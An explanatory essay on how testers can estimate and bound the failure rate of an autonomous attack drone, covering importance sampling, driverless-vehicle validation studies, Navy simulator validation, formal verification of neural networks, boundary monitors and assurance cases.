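The simplest method, called Monte Carlo simulation, is to draw missions at random from the operational profile, run them, and divide the failures by the runs. As with road deaths, random variation in the number of failures is about the square root of that number. The relative standard error of the estimated rate is therefore one over the square root, and getting it down to 10 percent takes about 100 failures. If the drone fails once in a million missions, that means 100 million runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general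 rule that a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ takes 10^(r+2) runs. (An upper bound is cheaper, since three million runs without a failure put the rate below one in a million at 95 percent confidence.)

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) simulated the planning software of a driverless truck. Each run took about 47 seconds on a cloud computer that costs $1.20 an hour. Running 100 million simulations would take one computer 150 years, or 1,000 computers about eight weeks, and would cost about $1.6 million. A weapons program could afford this once, but it might have to repeat the runs for each new software version. Measuring a failure rate of one in 100 million would cost a hundred times as much.

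### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gets the same estimate from far fewer runs by simulating dangerous missions more often than they occur. The failure rate p is again a sum over missions, with P(x) the probability of mission x in use and I(x) equal to 1 if the drone fails in it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose testers draw missions from a different mix, q(x), with more dangerous ones. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves p unchanged:

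p = Σ P(x) × I(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × I(x)

The last expression is an average over missions drawn from q, with each failure multiplied by a weight, W(x) = P(x)/q(x). After n runs, the testers can therefore estimate the rate as

p ≈ (1/n) × Σ W(xᵢ) × I(xᵢ)

If testers simulate a mission 5,000 times as often as it would occur in real use, they count each failure in it as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is correct on average as long as q, the distribution from which they draw simulated missions, gives some probability to every mission that can both occur and fail.

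Suppose a tractor stands beside a launcher in low sun on one mission in 10,000, and the drone attacks the tractor in 1 percent of those cases. If it never fails otherwise, its failure rate is one in a million. The testers put this scene into half of their 20,000 runs. (The figures are invented.)

| | Tractor beside launcher, low sun | All other missions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of missions in use | 0.01% | 99.99% |
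| Share of simulated runs | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each failure | 0.0002 | 2 |
| Runs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 0 |
| Weighted failures | 0.02 | 0 |

Dividing 0.02 by 20,000 gives one in a million. The relative standard error is about 10 percent, the same as for 100 million ordinary runs, because both methods produce about 100 failures.

### How the estimate can be falsely low

Suppose the drone also has a weakness that nobody suspects: on one ordinary mission in 100,000, it mistakes a stack of irrigation pipes for launch tubes. Its true failure rate is then about 11 in a million, but the 10,000 ordinary runs have only about a 10 percent chance of including such a failure. If they include none, the testers will report a rate of one in a million, give or take 10 percent, which is about one-eleventh of the true rate. If they include one, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to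 about 101 in a million, about nine times the true rate. The method is still correct on average over many repetitions, but the testers will probably run the study only once.

The margin of error can be small even when the simulation has missed most failures, because testers calculate it from the failures they have seen. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can happen even in a very simple system. In a version of its example, a drone crashes if a gust from the left exceeds four standard deviations or a gust from the right exceeds three. Testers who know only about gusts from the left center their simulated gusts on the left-hand threshold. After 10,000 runs, they estimate 32 crashes per million flights, with an apparent error of about 2 percent. Gusts from the right cause another 1,350 crashes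 per million flights, but the simulation will almost certainly never produce one strong enough to cause a crash.

Arief and colleagues propose training a classifier to identify a region that contains every failure, and estimating the probability of that whole region. This may overestimate the probability of failure but should not underestimate it. Their guarantee requires that making a dangerous condition more extreme never makes it safe again. That assumption is reasonable for gusts, but the drone's image recognition might fail in the light at four o'clock and work again at dusk.

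The testers in the table can still soundly claim that the weakness they knew about causes about one failure per million missions, and that all other causes together contribute fewer than about 300. The second figure comes from applying the rule of three to their 10,000 ordinary runs, which were plain random simulation and produced no failures. Importance sampling reduced the number of runs needed to estimate the first figure, but not the second.

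### The curse of rarity

Most of this work concerns driverless cars. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) uses "curse of rarity" to mean that dangerous events are so rare that most driving data contains almost no information about them. This differs from the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of variables describing them.

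Each problem makes the other harder to solve. Importance sampling deals with rarity, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, as Liu and Feng pointed out in a 2022 draft. The weight of a simulated drive is the product of one factor for each step at which the other cars may act differently from usual. If the simulator updates ten times a second and each factor varies by about 22 percent around 1, the average squared weight grows by 5 percent per step and exceeds two million after 30 seconds. A few runs with very large weights would then dominate the estimate. For this reason, most earlier methods could handle only short scenes with a few vehicles.

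Feng, Sun and colleagues avoided this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). In their simulator, the surrounding cars drive as people do in recorded traffic, except that at selected moments one car may cut in or brake dangerously. At all other steps the factor is exactly 1, so the weights stay manageable.

A neural network learns what probability to give that car's dangerous move. Ordinary training fails because nearly all the data comes from uneventful driving, so the researchers discarded the uneventful time steps, which were 99.3 percent of the total in one experiment, and joined the rest together. The network then learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

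They counted the runs needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30 percent, which takes about 30 crashes in ordinary traffic.

| Test | Runs in ordinary traffic | Runs with trained traffic | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,800 | 2,400 |
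| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles that the researchers fed into its software. All the figures count test runs and exclude the runs used to train the traffic, but the trained traffic also worked on a second car model without retraining.

The best evidence that the method gives the right answer comes from the two-lane highway, where Feng and colleagues also simulated about 234 million runs in ordinary traffic and found 1.58 crashes per ten million runs. The trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often, but after weighting, its crash rate agreed with the rate in ordinary traffic. The same check was not possible on the tracks because it would have required driving 25 million laps.

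The researchers also tried a more usual training method, in which the network controlling the traffic learned from the runs it was steering. This method underestimated the crash rate, which they discovered by comparing its result with ordinary simulation runs. Testers of a weapon that fails too rarely for ordinary simulation could not make that comparison.

### Michigan's driving test for machines

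In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. It describes two tests that outsiders could run on a driverless car without access to its software. One resembles a driver's license exam, and the other uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate.

The exam, the Behavioral Competency Test, covers 14 skills, such as turning left across traffic and stopping for a pedestrian. For each skill, the researchers choose a few numbers that define a case, such as the distance and relative speed of another car that cuts in. They fit the range of values to real driving, using 11,701 recorded cut-ins for that skill. They grade each case by how hard the tested car would have to brake, skip cases that are trivial or physically impossible, and test the riskiest of the rest most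 densely. The car faces each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

If the car passes every case, testers can state a specified level of confidence that it has the skill. This confidence rests on an assumption that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, so it is not a confidence level in the usual statistical sense. The assumption is plausible for braking distances, but less so for learned software that can respond very differently to similar inputs.

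In the other test, the Driving Intelligence Test, the car drives around a simulated town with traffic lights and roundabouts. At each moment, the simulator picks the vehicle most likely to cause a crash, makes its dangerous moves more frequent, and records the weights needed to correct for that increase.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, a free driving program that researchers often use. It passed on six of the 14 skills. Its crash rates on the skills it failed varied widely. It hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79 percent of runs, but crashed in under 3 percent of left turns across traffic.

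In about 3,500 laps of the simulated town, which took 936 hours, the program had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers also found faults that nobody had planned to test for. If another car edged into a small roundabout at the wrong moment, the program planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it.

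So the method can find unknown faults and estimate a crash rate. But this program crashes so often that 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would have produced about 100 crashes anyway. The result doesn't show that the method can measure the crash rate of a car as safe as a human driver, let alone one as safe as Waymo's. The best evidence that it can is still the 2023 highway experiment.

The researchers also tried the exam on a real Tesla, which passed all ten cases in two skills. That was only a demonstration.

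### Where the probabilities come from

Importance sampling corrects for the testers' choice of q, but it can't correct for errors in P, the assumed frequency of each situation. If the tractor actually stands beside the launcher on one mission in 1,000, rather than the assumed one in 10,000, the drone's failure rate is ten in a million. The simulation still gives one in a million, with a margin of 10 percent that accounts only for chance variation in sampling.

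For traffic, researchers can estimate P from abundant data. The Michigan team used recordings to model normal driving. The recordings contained too few crashes to model those the same way, so the team gave each simulated driver a small chance of temporarily overlooking a nearby vehicle, and adjusted these errors until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

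The match is impressive, but the adjustments may account for some of it. It also doesn't show that people would react to a driverless car the way they react to each other. Liu and Feng warned that a small absolute error in the model can be serious when the behavior that matters has a probability of around one in a million.

Nobody has comparable recordings of an enemy trying to fool a drone, and the enemy will change tactics once the drone is in use. Testers can still use simulation to estimate a failure rate for each tactic, such as hiding under netting or behind smoke, while the commander's staff judge how often each will occur. If the staff revise that judgment, testers don't have to run the simulations again. In the earlier example, changing the tractor's frequency from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 raises the weight of each failure from 0.0002 to 0.002, so the same 100 failures now give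 a rate of ten in a million. This method works only for situations that the simulator includes.

The simulator also has to reproduce what the weapon's sensors would detect. The Michigan team instead gave the driving program the true position of every object. A drone test that did the same would give the software the tractor's identity, so it would find no cases of mistaken identity. Artificial images avoid that problem but may differ from real ones enough to distort the results. The earlier experiments with thermal cameras showed that changing only the camera can cut a detector's score by a third.

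### Four live tests for a ship

Militaries check their simulators against live tests, but often have very few such tests. The US Navy needs to know how likely a ship is to stop every missile in a raid of anti-ship cruise missiles. Safety rules prevent it from firing most types of these missiles at a crewed ship, so it runs some of the tests on a remote-controlled ship. A briefing by IDA (2016) adds that no single test site lets a ship's missiles, decoys and other defenses work together.

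The Navy therefore built the Probability of Raid Annihilation Testbed, a set of linked simulations of the ship's radars, its weapons, the incoming missiles and the weather. DOT&E's *The Value of Rigorous Statistical and Analytical Techniques in Test & Evaluation* (2016) raises the question of how four live events could show that the testbed's results are meaningful.

*Validating the Probability of Raid Annihilation Testbed Using a Statistical Approach* (Thomas and Dickinson, 2015) describes how to check a simulation against only four live tests for the assault ship USS *America*. Each test would use a different type of threat. Counted as pass or fail, the tests would give only four data points, and four successes would support a success rate of just 47 percent. The paper instead compares measurements taken during each test. A typical test has two incoming missiles and four interceptors, so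 it yields two detection ranges, four miss distances and four intercept ranges.

For each measurement they fitted an equation such as

detection range = β₀ + β₁ × (live or simulated) + β₂ × (type of threat) + β₃ × (both together) + random error

If β₁ is clearly different from zero, simulated results differ from live ones. If β₃ is clearly different from zero, that difference depends on the type of threat. The two missiles in one test tend to have similar detection ranges, so they are not independent. In a made-up data set with no real difference between live and simulated results, an analysis that treated the missiles as independent found a statistically significant difference.

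With 20 simulated runs for each threat, the method had a 49 to 79 percent chance of detecting a difference between simulated and live results as large as the normal variation between tests (one standard deviation). More simulated runs would hardly help, because there would still be only four live shots. Thomas and Dickinson acknowledged that failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than proving a match. One live shot per threat also can't show whether the simulator has the wrong average or the wrong amount of variation.

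An error of one standard deviation matters much more for rare failures than for typical performance. Suppose a ship fails to stop a raid when it detects the missiles at a range at least four standard deviations below average. If detection ranges follow a normal distribution, that happens in about 32 raids per million. If the real average is one standard deviation shorter than the simulated one, the same threshold is only three standard deviations below average, and the ship fails in about 1,350 raids per million. The Navy's comparison would have a 21 to 51 percent chance of missing this error, which raises the failure rate 43-fold.

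Current Pentagon rules address part of this problem. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires testers to use live data to quantify the uncertainty in a simulator's results, and to approve the simulator only for the part of the operating envelope where they have validated it. But it allows simulated threats where real ones are unavailable, and live data can be slow to arrive. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E reported that the Navy had still not finished tests from its 2008 plan for the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* and the littoral combat ships.

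Cheap drones make this kind of validation easier because testers could fly several hundred missions and compare the recognition distances and match scores with simulated ones. That would catch fairly small errors in ordinary conditions, but testers would still have to assume that a simulator accurate in those conditions is also accurate in the rare ones that cause failures.

### Searching for failures

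Testers who only want to find weaknesses don't need to know how often each situation occurs. They can run an algorithm that searches for failures and uses near misses to choose the next tests. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes this approach, which it calls falsification, from estimating a probability of failure.

Warner and colleagues, from Stanford and the truck developer Torc Robotics, tried two such methods on a truck's planning software. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while errors distort the truck's estimate of its position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. One method, adaptive stress testing, rewards an algorithm for finding errors that cause a collision, with a larger reward for likelier errors. The trained algorithm caused collisions in 94.6 percent of 300 runs. The other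 method trains a model of the kind used to generate images on the most dangerous errors found so far, then uses it to produce new ones. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs.

The 94.6 percent measures how well the algorithm learned to cause collisions, not how often the truck would crash. By the rule of three, the 2,000 random runs put only an upper limit on the crash rate, 0.15 percent per cut-in, if the simulated errors are realistic. The researchers chose errors at the limit of what the truck's sensor specification allows, so a sensor that meets the specification should do better.

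Adaptive stress testing found more collisions, but the other method may have been more useful. Adaptive stress testing tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly, while the other method found failures that were more varied and more likely to occur. Of the nine collisions the other method found, four were unavoidable because the truck couldn't have braked hard enough, and five were the planner's fault. Each collision cost about 50 cents in computing time to find.

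For a weapon, such a search would automate part of the adversarial testing that the Pentagon's guidebook recommends. Engineers can fix the weaknesses it finds, or add them to the mix of missions used for importance sampling so that the sampling no longer misses them. But a search that finds nothing doesn't establish an upper limit on the failure rate. An algorithm that keeps returning to one kind of failure can also miss others, however long it runs.

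## Formal proof of what a system will not do

Within limits, formal verification can rule out failures that a search could miss. It is a mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. If engineers prove that the drone never turns too sharply for its airframe in any wind up to 12 meters per second, the proof covers a wind of 11.7 however rarely it occurs. The time a proof takes doesn't depend on how rare a failure would be, so a proof can support claims that would take a million years to test.

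The Department of Defense guidebook lists several methods. In model checking, a tool checks whether a finite model of the system has the desired property. In theorem proving, engineers use interactive software to construct a proof. Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. For neural networks, verification tools mostly calculate bounds on the output.

### Bounding a two-neuron network

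Imagine a tiny network that steers the drone back when it strays off course. Its input x is the distance off course in hundreds of meters, from 0 to 2. Its two neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

and the turn rate, in degrees per second, is

y = 10h₁ − 10h₂

The airframe can withstand up to 15 degrees per second, and engineers want to prove that y never exceeds that limit. Testing many values of x would reveal no violation, but it would always leave values in between untested.

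A quick way to cover every x from 0 to 2 is to bound each neuron separately. Over that range, h₁ stays between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1, so the turn rate is at most 10 × 2 − 10 × 0 = 20. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it combines h₁ = 2, which requires x to be 2, with h₂ = 0, which requires x to be at most 1.

Splitting the interval at x = 1 solves the problem. Below 1, the second neuron outputs zero, so y = 10x, which is at most 10. Above 1, y = 10x − 10(x − 1) = 10. The turn rate is therefore at most 10 degrees per second for all of the infinitely many inputs. If the airframe could withstand only 8 degrees per second, the same analysis would produce a counterexample, such as x = 0.9, where the turn rate is 9.

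Verification tools do this on a larger scale, splitting a problem into cases wherever the bounds are too loose. Neurons of this kind, called rectified linear units, can each be on or off, so a network with 300 of them could require checking up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Good tools avoid checking nearly all of these cases, but no known method is fast for every network.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

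The ACAS Xu system tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. One version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which worried engineers because certified aircraft computers have little memory. As a possible replacement, developers trained 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

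Certifiers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, that many encounters without a failure would put the failure rate below two in a million for encounters drawn from the same mix. That result would not show that the networks never give bad advice between the tested points.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks, for example that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and directly ahead. They proved that the property held in 130 of 171 combinations of a network and a property, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. One counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

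The proofs were slow. For one property, they took an average of 2.7 hours per network. For another, a single network took 50 hours.

### What verification tools can prove in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled 186 such combinations for ACAS Xu, each within 116 seconds. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement since 2017.

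The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 percent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The problems came in 24 sets, up from 16 a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner's results varied widely between sets.

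| What the networks do | Parameters | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predict the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 6 minutes | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classify images (VGG16, a large older network) | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classify images (a medium-sized network) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
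| Classify images (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognize traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The overall 94 percent depends on the mix of problems. Almost a third of them concerned small text classifiers, and the winner settled every one. It settled 91 percent of the rest.

A network's structure, as well as its size, affects how hard it is to verify. The transformers are far smaller than VGG16, but they combine their inputs in more complicated ways, which makes tight bounds harder to calculate. Many of today's most capable models are transformers, so a drone that used one might recognize targets better but be harder to verify.

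The aircraft-part networks come from Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment and wants methods that certification authorities will accept. One property it proposed is that the predicted lifetime stays within an expected range when the sensor readings are within given ranges. This property is useful to a maintenance engineer. The 17 counterexamples show where predictions violate the specified properties.

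For image classifiers, the usual property is robustness, which means the label must stay the same when every pixel changes slightly. In the transformer problems, the change could be up to 1/255 of the full brightness range. One set of problems used a small object detector, which is closer to what the drone needs. The detector had to find the same object after any small change to a 52-by-52-pixel picture, and the winner proved this for 66 of 72 problems.

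Each of these proofs covers only pictures very close to one original, so developers also count how many test pictures have such a proof. One network, trained to be easy to verify, labeled 83.5 percent of small photographs correctly. The winning tool could prove that the label was correct and robust to changes of up to 2/255 for 66.0 percent of the photographs. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Even for specially trained networks, many pictures have no proof, and allowing larger changes also reduced accuracy.

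Verification tools can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer, and the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but ten of its answers on other problems were wrong or unsupported. The designers of the transformer set had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would probably have gone unnoticed.

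Many verification tools also reason about exact numbers, while real computers round them. A proof about exact numbers would have missed the Patriot's clock fault, which was a rounding error. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that others can check.

### Proofs about a whole control loop

A network that controls an aircraft affects its own next input, because each command moves the aircraft. A sequence of individually safe commands may still produce an unsafe flight. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools handled 12 such control loops.

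The tools take a range of starting states and calculate a region that contains every state the system could reach by the next step. They repeat this until the end of the period. If no region touches a forbidden zone, the system is safe. To be sure of including every reachable state, the tools make the regions somewhat too large, and the excess can grow with each step.

One of the tools, CORA, took 33 seconds to prove that a simulated quadrotor comes within six centimeters of its target altitude in five seconds. The proof covers every starting position within 40 centimeters of a central point along each axis, and a range of starting velocities. For a spacecraft approaching another to dock, simulated runs looked stable, but the regions of possible states that CORA computed grew so large that its analysis was inconclusive.

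How developers train a network also affects how long it takes to verify. For a robot that had to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary network but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole ranges of states.

The assumptions can decide the result. In one problem, a plane is descending from about 130 feet above another and must stay at least 100 feet away from it vertically for the next ten seconds. A neural network advises the pilot once a second, and the pilot can follow each advisory with more or less acceleration. CORA's results were:

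| Plane's initial descent (feet per second) | If the pilot always accelerates moderately | If the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Safe | Safe |
| 22.5 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 25.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 28.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Testers who tried only the slowest descent would have seen no problem, while the proofs and counterexamples together show where the danger begins.

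These control problems cover seconds, but the drone may search for ten minutes. With a command every tenth of a second, that is 6,000 steps. Engineers can avoid following them all if they find a set of safe states and prove that a system inside the set is still inside it one step later. A flight that starts in the set then stays safe, however long it lasts. The 2026 verification competition had 12 problems of this kind, for systems with two to six state variables, and the winner proved six and refuted six.

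For formal verification tools, the Pentagon's guidebook refers testers to High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, a program of the research agency DARPA. It also warns that formal verification requires expensive expertise and may not suit systems with complex physical interactions.

### Writing down the property

A verification tool can check only the properties people write down, and people sometimes write down the wrong ones. One ACAS Xu property was that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice when another aircraft is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 networks but later judged the behavior acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. The counterexamples prompted engineers to reconsider the property, but engineers have less reason to re-examine a badly written property that the tool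 proves.

Nobody can write the property for the drone's most important decision, whether a target is lawful, because there is no formal definition of a lawful target that a tool could apply to a picture. Lawfulness can depend on whether the target's crew is surrendering, or on how many civilians are nearby and how much the attack would achieve. Even "tractor" has no exact definition in terms of pixels, which is why developers train a network to recognize one.

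Engineers can specify robustness formally, but it is a poor substitute for correctness, because a network that labeled every picture "launcher" would be perfectly robust.

### Modeling the sensors and the world

Statements about pixels also have to be connected to the physical world. Daggitt (2025) divides this work into separate proofs. For the drone, a network proof would show that the software gives certain outputs for certain pictures. An embedding proof would show that those pictures correspond to the intended objects. An environment proof would show that the whole drone behaves safely if it treats those objects correctly. Daggitt lists existing tools for environment proofs but only question marks for embedding proofs.

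Engineers can partly get around this by including a model of the camera in the proof. Another set of competition problems involved a neural network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera pictures. The designers joined it to a second network that generates a picture from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent its surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, so a tool can check whole ranges of positions and headings at once. The best tools settled all 60 problems, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other.

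These proofs cover only pictures that the second network can generate, which may not show a wet taxiway or the effects of a dirty lens. Like simulations, the proofs depend on how realistic the artificial pictures are.

Proofs about control loops also assume that the equations of motion are correct. A proof produced with CORA shows that a car with automatic cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front slows down. The proof assumes a particular braking command for the front car and a known amount of air drag, so it gives no guarantee if the driver in front brakes harder.

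If the assumptions behind a proof fail on one mission in 500, the proof alone can't show a failure rate below one in 500. Engineers would have to estimate from measurements how often the assumptions fail, and those estimates would have the same statistical limits as any other test result.

### Conditions outside the stated set

The Department of Defense guidebook lists predictable behavior "even in complex and unforeseen situations" among the benefits of formal verification. This is true only of unforeseen situations that fall within the stated set of situations.

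Suppose the Patriot's designers had proved, accounting for rounding error, that the radar would keep track of a Scud during its first eight hours of running. The proof would have been correct, but the battery at Dhahran would still have failed because it had been running for far longer. If the designers had tried to prove the same for every running time, they would have found a counterexample at about 20 hours.

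A robustness proof for a picture of an ordinary tractor also doesn't cover the tractor with a welded cage, because the cage changes many pixels by far more than 2/255. Another proof of the same kind would help only if someone had thought to account for cages.

The limits of a proof are at least explicit. The drone's software can check whether the wind or its running time exceeds a stated limit, but it can't as easily check whether a vehicle belongs to a type that nobody considered.

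### Cheaper proofs with AI

Most software isn't formally verified because the work involved is too great. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes writing machine-checked proofs as a daunting task that has required "enormous human effort". In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, Vojdani (2026) says the weakness of formal verification is the effort that modeling takes, while AI agents tend to make things up. The two complement each other because a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it.

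AI can already write some verified programs. *Provably Safe AI*, an undated talk, gives success rates of 27 percent in the language Lean, 44 percent in Rust and 82 percent in Dafny, and predicts rapid improvement. It also mentions a project to verify the messaging app Signal. Willison (2025) reported computer scientist Martin Kleppmann's prediction that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream programming.

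One result from the 2026 competition supports this prediction. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the AI coding agent Claude Code to write a new verification tool, Vibecheck, in two months. It came second, settling 3,108 problems in the main track, and the organizers recorded no wrong answers from it. Vibecheck checks neural networks rather than writing proofs about ordinary programs, but it shows that a small team can now build a competitive tool quickly. This suggests that costs are falling but does not measure by how much.

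Cheaper proofs would help most with the conventional parts of the drone's software, such as its mission timer. Engineers could also repeat a proof after every software update. An update may invalidate the results of thousands of test flights, but a tool can check the new version against the same property in minutes or hours.

AI can narrow the specification gap by drafting properties for engineers to review. Someone still has to decide whether a property expresses what the commander wants, which a proof checker can't do. Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't make a camera model more accurate or extend a proof to conditions that nobody included.

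Combining proofs about ordinary software with proofs about neural networks also remains difficult. Daggitt (2026) notes that even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters, so merely writing one into a theorem-proving program may crash the program.

### A boundary the drone will not cross

Engineers can prove useful things about the drone without proving that it recognizes targets. Suppose it must stay inside its two-kilometer search square because there is a village beyond the edge. A small program called the monitor checks the drone's position ten times a second and makes it turn back if it gets too close to the edge. Engineers verify the monitor but don't have to prove anything about the search software, because the monitor can override it at run time.

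The monitor has to allow for three distances. (The figures are invented.)

| What the monitor must allow for | Largest distance |
|---|---|
| Flight between checks, at up to 42 meters per second | 4.2 m |
| Turning back in the strongest permitted wind | 105 m |
| Error in the estimated position | 20 m |
| **Total** | **129.2 m** |

If the monitor orders a turn whenever the drone's estimated position is within 130 meters of the edge, the drone can't cross the edge. At the last check before the monitor orders a turn, the drone is at least 110 meters from the edge, even with the largest position error. It flies at most 4.2 meters before the next check, which leaves at least 105.8 meters, and it needs only 105 to turn back. This holds for every route and every mistake the search software could make. Testing alone would require three million flights without a crossing to show that the drone crosses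 the edge on fewer than one flight in a million.

Because of the guarantee, the drone can't properly search the strip along the edges, which takes up about a quarter of the square. Engineers could make the strip narrower with a slower drone or a more accurate position sensor.

The same approach works for fuel and time. A monitor can send the drone home while it still has enough fuel to return against the strongest permitted wind. A timer can end the search when the mission's time runs out. Together, these limits address the Pentagon directive's requirement that a weapon complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. They don't stop the drone from attacking a tractor inside the square, but they protect people outside it even when target recognition fails.

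The enemy can make the assumptions behind the boundary false. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, the position error may grow beyond 20 meters. The monitor can widen the strip as its position estimate becomes less certain, and end the mission before the strip fills the square. False satellite signals are more dangerous, because the monitor's estimate of the error may stay small while the drone is over the village.

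## What confidence a commander can be given

By the end of trials, the evidence on the commander's drone may include a proof that it stays inside its search square, along with results from several hundred live flights, thousands of simulated missions and a set of staged encounters with tractors. The commander can't read all of this, so someone has to work out what it shows overall and summarize it in a form a brigade staff can use.

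The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems states that no single method can produce enough evidence. Simulations and other methods that cover a great many situations can do so only because they simplify. The most accurate tests, such as operational trials, cost too much to cover more than a few situations. The guidebook therefore advises testers to alternate between the two kinds of test. If live trials contradict an earlier batch of cheap tests, the usual cause is a faulty model behind the cheap tests, so the testers fix the model and run the batch again.

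### Putting the argument in writing

The guidebook recommends combining the results in an assurance case, a structured written argument, with its evidence and assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe or effective for a stated use. The people writing the case break one broad claim into smaller ones until a particular piece of evidence can support each one. They also list and answer "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false.

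For the drone, the broad claim might be that it will rarely attack anything except a launcher when it searches open farmland in daylight.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The drone stays inside its search square | Proof about the monitor | False satellite signals |
| It seldom mistakes the staged vehicles for launchers | Staged encounters | Testers overlooked some mistakes |
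| The staged vehicles resemble those in the square | Reconnaissance photographs | Farmers alter their tractors |
| The fielded software is the software that flew in the trials | Version records | An urgent update |

The third row is the most useful because someone has to defend an assumption that would go unstated in an ordinary test report.

Combining the confidence in each claim is harder. If four claims each had a statistical bound at 95 percent confidence, the confidence that all four bounds hold could be as low as 80 percent. Raising that to 95 percent would take about 50 percent more testing for each claim. In this table, only the second claim has a statistical bound. If the assessors are 90 percent sure that the staged vehicles resemble the real ones, this argument can't make them more than 90 percent sure of the broad claim, however many encounters the testers stage. The guidebook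 acknowledges that assessing the overall confidence in an assurance case can be challenging.

The guidebook also allows weaker evidence about a system's main software if a validated monitor can block the software's unacceptable actions. That is reasonable for the first claim about the drone but not the second, because the monitor can't recognize a tractor.

The guidebook recommends AMLAS, a process that researchers at the University of York in Britain developed for assurance cases about machine learning. The British armed forces have required safety cases, a type of assurance case, for many years. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that it was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people who compiled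 it had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for 30 years. An assurance case therefore needs a reader who did not write it and who has time to look for defeaters.

### Certifying one task at a time

In task-based certification, a military approves a system for a few tasks and adds others as evidence arrives, much as an army qualifies soldiers in stages. The guidebook recommends not certifying a system for a task until it has proved trustworthy enough at that task.

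The drone's first certificate might cover flying on to a launcher that the operator selected before the link dropped. A second might let it search for launchers in areas that civilians have left, and a third might let it search where farmers are working. The commander would get a useful weapon early, and the riskiest use would be certified only after its own trials.

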